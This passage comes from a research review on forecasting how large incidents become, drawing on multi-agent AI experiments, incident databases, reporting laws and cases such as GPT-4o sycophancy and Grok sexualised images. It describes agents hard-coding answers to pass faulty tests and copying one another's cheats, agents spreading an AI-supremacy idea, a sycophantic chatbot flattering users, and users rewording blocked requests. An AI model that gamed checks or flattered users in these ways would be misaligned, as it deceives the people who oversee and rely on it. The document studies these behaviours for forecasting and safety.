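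Forecasting was also easier when the response was either too slow to matter or under the forecaster's control. Slammer did most of its spreading before people could react, and CrowdStrike could withdraw its own update. Spanish forecasters, by contrast, had to allow for decisions by the government and by millions of people, some of whom might respond to the forecast itself.

Where neither condition held, researchers did better by asking a narrower question. Dobson and Carreras estimated how often cascades of each size occur, and Cheng and colleagues predicted only whether a cascade would double from its current size. Both had thousands of similar cases to learn from, but neither method gives a narrow range for the final size of a single cascade that has just begun.

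A faulty AI model that gives bad answers directly to users resembles the CrowdStrike update, so the number of people reached should be fairly predictable. An error that AI agents pass to one another is more like a cascade of power failures, especially if the agents belong to several companies and nobody can switch them all off.

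## Experiments on how errors and cheating spread between AI agents

Researchers can set up a group of AI agents, plant one failure and count how many other agents repeat it. They then know where the failure started, which agents could see it and how much harm each round added, which people studying a real incident rarely know. The largest study of this kind, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), is about cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents were built on six AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vaid committed in writing to the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

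### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it. An agent could cheat by adding code just to pass that test. For example, if the test gave 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, the agent could add a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2.

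In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them. The check therefore accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

When agents knew that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

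The evidence is mixed on whether rejecting a cheat protects against its spread, though Vaid concludes that it offers little protection. Most agents copied a cheat that had been automatically labelled "rejected". But when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of those with no cheat to copy. If those two groups are comparable, the reviewer's decision removed nearly all of the effect of having a cheat to copy.

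Differences of this size can decide whether cheating grows or dies out. Suppose two agents see each cheat. If seeing an accepted cheat raises the share of agents that cheat from 33% to 94%, each cheat causes 1.22 more on average, and cheating grows. If seeing a rejected cheat raises the share only to 34%, each cheat causes 0.02 more on average, and the spread stops almost at once. These figures are rough because they combine several experiments, but they suggest that a forecaster should find out early whether a system has accepted the faulty work.

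Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning their teammates early, but their warnings had little effect once the system had accepted a cheat.

### Growth through a network

The network experiment most resembles a spreading incident. Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 positions each. Each agent had six neighbours, and one position in each network held a planted cheater. Some networks were regular grids, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, and others had random links. Honest agents posted warnings in some networks and stayed silent in others. All the live agents ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

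When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but warnings held it at 12%. The rise to 30% is an average escalation factor of about 1.4 per round. Three more rounds at that rate would bring the share to 82%, and growth would soon have to slow because few agents would be left to reach.

The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. The reported counts imply about 191 live agents per network, and only six of them (3%) could see the planted cheater's work at the start. About 21 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, so at least 15 must have cheated on their own. Because cheating started in so many places, these networks are probably more predictable than an incident that begins with one failure.

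Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 2% must average over very different situations, because at least 8% of the agents that could not see the planted cheater cheated in the first round. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the problems the agents worked on.

The amount of cheating depended heavily on the problem. None of the 3,055 agents included in the count for a second problem cheated, although cheating can carry over to new work once a cheat has been accepted. In separate experiments, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The counts suggest that the 3,055 agents came from four separate networks, so cheating probably never took hold there. A forecaster who applied the first problem's growth rate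 to the second would have predicted an outbreak that did not happen.

To compare these results with the war finding, we would need to know how much the final share varied between networks with the same set-up. Vaid plots the final shares but gives no figures for this variation, and plans to release the data on individual agents with the published article. Even with those data, the comparison will be weak because the samples are small. The first problem seems to have had only about two networks for each exact set-up. The four networks with silent honest agents would give 12 escalation factors in total, compared with the 1,415 that Clauset and colleagues had from civil wars.

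Chance alone gives a baseline for judging the missing figures. If each of the 191 agents in a network cheated independently with a probability of 30%, the share of agents that cheated would fall between 23% and 37% in about 95% of networks. A much wider spread, say from 10% to 60%, would mean that small early differences had grown as cheating passed from agent to agent.

### Differences between models

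One of the six models never cheated in Vaid's experiments, so a network built only from that model would have had no spread of cheating to forecast, at least on these tasks.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) also found large differences in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, which tested four set-ups in 20 scenarios. The agents took a harmful action 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40% to 95% of the time when they had to continue unsafe work that another agent had apparently begun. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore little help in forecasting how far a failure will spread once it has started.

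The ordinary rate may not have been low, because an agent that does nothing harmful in 20 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues measured only whether one agent continued the unsafe work, and they state that they did not demonstrate spread through several agents.

Later steps in the spread can be much harder than the first. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted an idea in one of six agents that shared a coding project. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. They had first used an automated search to select the wordings that spread best, so the results describe unusually infectious ideas.

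The idea often spread widely when the planted agent could message all the others, but when it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest, the spread usually failed at the second step. The planted agent had instructions to spread the idea, but the agents it persuaded did not. A forecaster who estimated the reproduction number from the first step would therefore have overestimated it. For power line outages, the same method would underestimate the number, because each outage caused more new ones as a cascade went on.

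Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or the two Claude models tested. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

However, mixing in stronger models may not be enough to stop cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on small open models could induce cheating in stronger closed ones. Cheating can also lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat, so the harm could grow even if no other agents copied them.

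### False statements in a chain

Errors can also fade as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions in chains of two or three. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

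The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in 250 chains of two agents, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in 250 chains of three. Each step thus multiplied the score by about 0.8, whereas cheating in the silent networks grew by a factor of 1.4.

But most of the later agents ran on better models. GPT-5.3 has the same average score as the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B has the same average score as the third agents, to six decimal places. The main experiment must therefore have put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third every time. So the score could have fallen along the chain even if no agent had corrected another.

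A comparison of all six possible orders helps to separate the two explanations.

| First agent | Second agent | Last agent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.3 | LLaMA-3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3-70B | GPT-5.3 | 0.338 |

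GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, so seeing the other answers cut its score by about a fifth. Errors did fade, but less than the main experiment's fall of more than a third suggests.

Even so, agents made 7.3% of the tracked claims worse and left another 21.3% in place as errors. They corrected or weakened 54.6%, and deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2%. That last group helps to explain why factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deleting claims can improve an error score while making the answer less informative.

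Jamshidi and colleagues propose an equation for how the score changes from one agent to the next:

new score = α × previous score + δ

α is the share of the earlier error that carries over, and δ is the error the question itself adds each time. If α is below 1, the score settles at δ ÷ (1 − α). With δ at zero and α at 0.8, the three-agent score of 0.422 would fall to about 0.06 by the tenth agent. With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.13, it would never fall below 0.26. The two versions give similar scores for the third agent (0.27 and 0.30), so they are hard to tell apart in short chains. The paper describes plans for chains of five and seven agents and for planted errors, but reports no results from them and doesn't test the equation's forecasts.

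### Predicting a system's errors from its parts

A developer might instead test each agent separately and calculate how an error would pass through the whole system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* with a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). They run the same task with and without a planted error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. They use many such pairs of runs to estimate how strongly each agent passes a change on.

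The calculation then multiplies these responses along every route through the system and adds up the routes. Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three agents pass on 50%, 90% and 50% of any change they receive. If the first agent sends its output to both of the others, and the second also reports to the third, there are two routes:

- through all three agents: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18
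- from the first agent straight to the third: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

The predicted change in the final answer is 0.38. The numbers in this example are invented, and REPA itself tracks four kinds of error at once. The system runs for a fixed number of steps, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate when the spread will stop, which is a large part of the difficulty of forecasting wars.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on new questions, using six ways of organising the agents and three Qwen models. They compared it with simpler methods that predict the final change directly from the initial change. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a method ranks the tested conditions in the correct order of severity, and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

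| Model | Rank correlation: REPA | Rank correlation: best simpler method | Average error: REPA | Average error: best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the amount of change. An average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. In a wider test on ten subjects, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. Rank correlations were high for questions about both DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but the average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. A developer could use such predictions to choose the sturdier of two designs, but not to forecast the harm within a narrow range.

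When all agents with access to the shared input received the error at the start, the accuracy of final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In these systems, a forecaster would learn a lot by finding out how many agents received the error at the start.

The effect of an error also depended on the system's design. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback.

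To use REPA, a forecaster has to know which error entered the system and where, which may not be known early in an incident. In 77% of cases in a separate test, a related method identified the agent that had been switched off, compared with 43% for a simple comparison of local changes. But that test also relied on a healthy run of the same task. Stable estimates also require about 100 measurements per agent, which a developer can feasibly collect for its own agents but would find much harder to collect for those of other companies.

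The researchers used an AI model to score the changes for the main predictions. They told it about the planted error and instructed it not to treat that information as evidence, but the information may still have influenced its scores.

### Outside the test network

A run at Google DeepMind was closer to a real incident because nobody planted the first failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures with instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grading system, and the method spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported the cheating. According to Vaid, the agents that reported it had no tools to stop it. This was only one run, so we don't know whether a repeat would have produced a much lower or higher share of cheating agents.

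Agents in deployed systems also choose what to look at, which makes spread harder to measure. After a real incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore have been agents already inclined to cheat gathering in one place. In controlled experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing which agents see the cheat.

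The experiments were also small, and four rounds are too few to show whether a network that escalates quickly tends to keep doing so, or how often cheating stops by itself. The networks were closed, so no new agents could join and no outside company could spread the fault further. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, from simulation to gradually wider use, because no single test before release reliably predicts how interacting agents will behave.

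Researchers could make the missing measurement of variation fairly simply by running 50 networks with the same problem, links and planted cheater, and publishing the share of cheating agents in each network after every round. They could then estimate the typical variation in final size to within about 10% to 20%. With networks the size of Vaid's, this would take about 38,000 submissions, roughly four times as many as in the existing network experiment.

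## What incident databases and reporting rules reveal about size

In an experiment, researchers can count every agent that cheats in every round, but someone forecasting a real incident has to work from news articles, company statements and reports to regulators. These often arrive late and seldom break down the harm by day. Clauset and colleagues had an estimate of deaths for each year of each war, but no public database of AI incidents has anything similar yet.

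### What the databases record

Zhang and colleagues built RiskNet from news reports, using a language model to extract each event's start and end, place, cause, outcome, type of harm and severity. They did not extract how much harm had occurred by each date, and most news reports probably don't include this. The start and end times might help researchers estimate stopping rates, although coverage can end long before the harm does.

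The articles have dates, so a researcher could calculate escalation factors for news coverage. But the 30% of incidents with a single report have no factor, and only about 3.5% have more than 20 reports. A minimum like the war study's 25 deaths a year would exclude almost all incidents.

The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail with an exponent of about 2.53. This means that about 3 in 100 incidents that pass a given large number of reports also pass ten times that number. Among large interstate wars, about 30 in 100 that pass a given number of deaths also pass ten times that number.

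Part of that difference may come from how Zhang and colleagues grouped the reports. A report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, one group grew to more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection. The strict rule prevents this, but it relies on searches that return only the 150 most similar reports. The largest group has 151 reports, one more than a single search returns, so the search limit may have kept larger groups from forming. The exponent is therefore weak evidence even about attention.

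The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds ratings to entries from the AI Incident Database, comes closer to measuring harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker's June 2026 data, each rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm.

These ratings rank harms but don't measure amounts. An incident rated 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2, so dividing one rating by another doesn't give an escalation factor. The scale also doesn't show differences between the largest incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5, but the money lost in two of those 10 could differ by a factor of a thousand.

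Giudici and colleagues also measured how concentrated the ratings are, and found the highest concentration for environmental and infrastructure harm. They suggest that such categories may deserve a closer look when governments set priorities. But the environmental ratings are concentrated because nearly all of them are low, and the category came last when they measured how far ratings lean towards the severe end. The tracker has fields for the number of people involved, which would be more useful for studying size, but this analysis doesn't use them.

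Severity ratings can also miss obvious harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses severity ratings for 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved self-driving or partly automated cars. None had the top rating, although people died in at least two. The ratings record an incident's impact on national security, so a fatal crash can receive a low rating.

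Existing forecasts of AI incidents mostly predict how many will occur, not how large each will become. Abraham and colleagues, for example, combined three models to forecast an average of 9.3 deepfake incidents a month over the following year. The highest of the three forecasts was nearly twice the lowest.

### A check against collision reports

Abraham and colleagues study AI incidents with methods from public-health agencies, which often have to act on incomplete case counts. They assign each month to one of six phases rather than estimating an exact level of risk. The first four phases are no recorded incidents, rare incidents, rapid expansion and a persistently high level. In the last two, safeguards have reduced the harm.

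Their method tries to correct the monthly count before assigning a phase. It adds an estimate of the reports still to come, divides by exposure (how much people use the technology) and uses Google searches to adjust for public attention.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where the result can be checked, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

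The two monthly series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation only to 0.20, so a simple delay doesn't explain the mismatch.

The phases rarely matched either. They agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement:

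(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This low figure partly reflects how few incidents the database contains. It had none in 54% of the months, while California received at least one collision report in every month, so those months could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That is still poor agreement. (The paper counts 85 months in total, although the dates it gives cover only 74.)

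The two records also cover partly different events. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a human driver at the wheel. One of its three most severe entries is about a navigation app during a wildfire, and another is about Tesla's claims about its software. Neither is a collision that a company would report to California. The comparison shows that the database can't replace a collision count, but it doesn't show how many Californian collisions the database misses.

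Attention and harm even moved in opposite directions after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise had been reporting 6 to 8 collisions a month, and the number fell almost to zero. Meanwhile, the database series rose slightly because the suspension attracted so much coverage. A forecaster with only the news record could have concluded that the problem was escalating when it had ended.

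Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more information from the database than a statistical model can. They kept only Californian incidents, left out Teslas and read the reports. From these they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen the collision data. In a real test, experts would have to identify a turning point while it was happening.

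### Harm per use

A rising incident count can mean that a technology has become more dangerous or just that more people use it. For self-driving cars, the database recorded 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, while test cars in California drove 23.4 million miles. That gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, though this figure divides incidents from several states by mileage from California alone. The monthly rate fell slightly over those four years, but the decline could easily be due to chance.

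Chatbots and AI agents have no equivalent of mileage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company. They measure use by combining the number of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. They measure incidents by combining database entries, lawsuits, and actions by OpenAI and Anthropic against harmful content and accounts.

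From 2023 to 2025, AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and AI use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. The size of the fall depends heavily on the measures used. Database entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% in one year.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio does not measure how losses are distributed, so incidents could become rarer per use while the largest ones grow. They suspect that the worst cases are becoming more severe.

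Growth in use also makes past incidents a misleading guide to size. If use grows 350% a year, it is 4.5 times as high after one year, so a fault that reaches the same share of users for the same length of time would harm 4.5 times as many people. A forecaster who relies on the sizes of older incidents should therefore compare the share of users harmed, where possible, instead of the number.

### Deepfakes and the tools behind them

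No authority counts deepfakes the way California counts collisions. Abraham and colleagues used 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 in the AI Incident Database. They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Abraham and colleagues found a lasting shift in recorded deepfake incidents in March 2022. The database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before then and an average of 6.5 a month afterwards. Even after the corrections for exposure and attention, the average over the remaining 43 months was higher than before. They call the shift irreversible.

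A more detailed analysis in the paper's appendix makes that less certain. From February 2025, the corrected level was back near its long-term average, although the database was recording 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever before. The recovery is real only if the tools' popularity is a good measure of how much people use them. The cause of the shift is also unclear. The paper links it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both first appeared in 2023.

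Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference between deepfakes and self-driving cars to who controls the technology. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber could halt its whole fleet. Users had copied deepfake tools thousands of times, so no company or regulator could recall them.

The incident counts offer little support for this explanation, though it is plausible. None of the 17 events tested for self-driving cars, which included fatal crashes, new rules and suspensions, had a statistically significant effect on the number of incidents in the database. The clearest result for deepfakes is a fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but the database was then recording only one deepfake incident every three to five months, so a fall would be hard to distinguish from chance.

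The shift also concerns a whole category of incidents. A single deepfake scam can still end quickly, for instance if the police arrest the people behind it. But if thousands of people have copied a tool, someone forecasting its total harm can't assume that the harm will ever stop.

### Reports that have not arrived

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days. According to the curve they fitted, however, half of the reports appeared within about 17 days, and a minority of very late ones raised the average. Some of the late reports may be follow-up articles about incidents the public already knew about.

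Reporting delays can make a steady incident seem to escalate or subside. Suppose a fault causes 100 harms a day, and each day's harms are reported over five days, 20 on the day they occur and 20 on each of the next four days.

| Day | Actual harms | Reports arriving that day | Harms known for that day by the end of day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
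| 4 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The true escalation factor is 1 throughout, but sorting the 300 reports by arrival makes the incident appear to grow fivefold, while sorting them by the date of the harm makes it appear to shrink by 80%.

A nowcast corrects for reporting delays by dividing the number of reports received so far by the share expected to have arrived. If a forecaster has 20 reports and expects 40% to have arrived, the estimate is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 harms. If the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the estimate ranges from about 33 to 100.

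More reports reduce the error due to chance, but not the uncertainty about what share of harms gets reported. If that share is known to be exactly 40%, chance alone leaves a range of about 33 to 67 harms for 20 reports, and about 4,830 to 5,170 for 2,000 reports. But if the share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, 2,000 reports are compatible with anything from 3,333 to 10,000 harms.

The share of harms already reported is hard to know early in a new kind of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the median reporting delay was only one day. A forecaster who has 20 reports after one day would estimate about 40 harms using the deepfake delays, but nearly 150 using the delays for self-driving cars. The share can also change during an incident. If a news story prompts victims to come forward and the share reporting on the same day rises from 20% to 60%, the daily count will triple without any additional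 harm.

For the most recent month, Abraham and colleagues allowed their nowcast of deepfake incidents to multiply the count by up to five. At a multiplier of five, one additional report raises the estimate by five incidents. A forecaster who calculates an escalation factor from the nowcast will carry any error in that estimate into every later period.

### A breach count that took 17 months to settle

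The theft of medical data from Change Healthcare, a US company that processes health insurance claims, was not an AI incident, but it shows how long an official count can take. Intruders copied the data in February 2024. The company then reported these figures to the US Department of Health and Human Services:

| Date of report | People affected |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 500 |
| October 2024 | about 100 million |
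| January 2025 | about 190 million |
| July 2025 | about 192.7 million |

The 500 was a placeholder. The department publicly lists breaches that affect at least 500 people, and companies often enter that number when they don't yet know the total. The placeholder isn't a partial count of the people affected, so a nowcast can't correct it.

The numbers in the table grew because the company was still working out whose data the stolen files contained, not because of any new theft. A forecaster who treated the reports as stages of a spreading incident would have calculated an escalation factor of about 200,000, then 0.9, then 0.03.

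A rough guess at the size of the Change Healthcare breach was much closer to the latest count than the first official figure, which was a placeholder. In May 2024, Andrew Witty, the chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company, told Congress that the breach might affect a third of Americans, or about 110 million people. The latest count is 1.7 times his guess and about 385,000 times the placeholder. An early report would therefore be more useful if it included a rough range, even one the company expects to revise.

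### What companies have to report

The main laws set different deadlines for the first report and different rules for later reports. The table also includes the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
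| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No fixed schedule |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A complete report must follow an incomplete one |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution |

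These deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long the harm can go unnoticed. Automated monitoring doesn't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

California doesn't require a company to state how many people an incident harmed. Its report has to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the EU code, reports should cover more, including the resulting harm, the people affected, and the start and end dates.

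Sidhu and colleagues point out that the impact questions in the European Commission's draft reporting template for high-risk systems focus on users, while the OECD's framework also covers other groups. A count of users would miss people like the victims of the Taiwanese romance scam, who never used the voice-changing software.

Of these rules, the EU code comes closest to producing a series like the one for wars. An incident that lasted three months could lead to a first report and about three updates. If each gave a running total in the same unit, researchers could calculate three escalation factors. But an incident that ended within a day would produce only one total, however sharply it escalated from hour to hour.

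Researchers may not see the reports anyway. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. In the EU, reports under Article 73 may accumulate slowly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about which incidents the EU rules cover. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the AI Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did cover an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future ones. If companies report only incidents that clearly qualify, the records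 will omit many that stayed small and make escalation look more common than it is.

The purpose of a reporting system can affect the figures too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages companies from reporting. That prospect could also lead a company that does report to give the lowest estimate of harm it can defend.

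American aviation deals with this through a separate voluntary reporting system. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it and keeps the identities of those who report confidential. A similar body for AI could collect hourly or daily counts of harm, which companies may be reluctant to give to a regulator.

### How the records compare with battle deaths

Counts of battle deaths are often no more precise than early counts of AI harm, as the estimates for the Gulf War show. But the PRIO dataset gives low and high figures, so readers can see how uncertain each count is. AI incident databases usually give a single figure or none.

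AI developers could eventually produce better counts than researchers have for wars. A company that keeps logs of its chatbot's answers may be able to find every wrong one and the minute it was sent. Finding out who acted on those answers is harder, and privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep the logs. Sidhu and colleagues note that the records kept by AI agents may not be detailed enough to trace an error from one agent to another.

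Researchers testing early forecasts would also need to know what each count was at the time. UCDP publishes provisional monthly counts of deaths in armed conflicts and revises them later. If an AI incident database replaced old figures with new ones, a researcher could test a forecast from the third hour of an incident using data that nobody had until months later. The forecast would then seem more accurate than it could have been. Keeping every estimate, with its date and its low and high values, would prevent this and show how quickly the uncertainty shrinks.

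## AI incidents followed from first sign to end

Companies, journalists and researchers have published enough about a few well-known AI incidents to reconstruct at least a rough timeline of each. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much anyone could have forecast from the first report.

### A chatbot update withdrawn within days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about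 24 hours. On April 29 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The first sign came before the release, when some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But people tend to like flattery, so the users' approval was a poor way to detect it. A forecaster who relied on their approval would have predicted a successful update.

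The number of people exposed could grow quickly only during the rollout, and OpenAI controlled its pace. From Friday on, the daily escalation factor for that number must have been close to 1. Neowin gives 500 million active users, which is an upper limit on the number exposed. The main unknown was when OpenAI would withdraw the update. It was fully in place for about three days, so another week would have more than tripled total exposure, measured in user-days.

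The harm is much less certain than the exposure, because OpenAI has given no count of it. If one user in a million made a damaging decision because of the update, that would be 500 people; at one in 10,000, it would be 50,000. On the first day, a forecaster could have worked out how many people were exposed, but the timeline alone does not narrow this hundredfold range of harm.

Even the start date depends on how the incident is defined. OpenAI writes that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The incident lasted about five days if it was the faulty update, but it began earlier if it was the model's general tendency to flatter, which the rollback only returned to its previous level. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also suggests that the tendency outlasted the rollback, since it describes further fixes that were still being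 tested afterward.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has a public account on the social network X, where it alters photos at users' request and posts the results. xAI introduced this image-editing feature in December 2025, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). Users soon began asking for sexualised versions of photos of real women and children. Because Grok's answers were public, outsiders could count them, which is rare for an AI incident.

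The early reports gave little information about scale. A timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, shows that on December 28 the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and AI Forensics published the first large-scale analysis on January 5. It found that about half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal attire, but this figure doesn't show how many such images there were in total. On January 6, Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) reported that X seemed to be blocking some requests and that users were rewording them to get similar results.

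On January 7, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that a researcher had counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.

Estimates of the total came out on January 22. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days up to December 30 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, an escalation factor of about 14. In the civil war data, a further year of fighting brings a tenfold or greater rise only about 1% of the time.

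Conger and colleagues date the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, but the growth seems to have started earlier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a total of 4.6 million images for the eleven days from December 29. Subtracting the 4.4 million leaves about 200,000 for December 29 and 30, or 100,000 a day, compared with about 16,000 a day in the week before. The totals are too heavily rounded to show reliably how much the daily rate rose, and any factor from about 2 to 14 would fit.

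So a forecaster with daily counts could have seen on December 30 that the incident was escalating, but could not have predicted how far it would go, because outsiders couldn't know what Musk would post the next day. A forecast that the next nine days would resemble the last nine would have been too low by a factor of 14.

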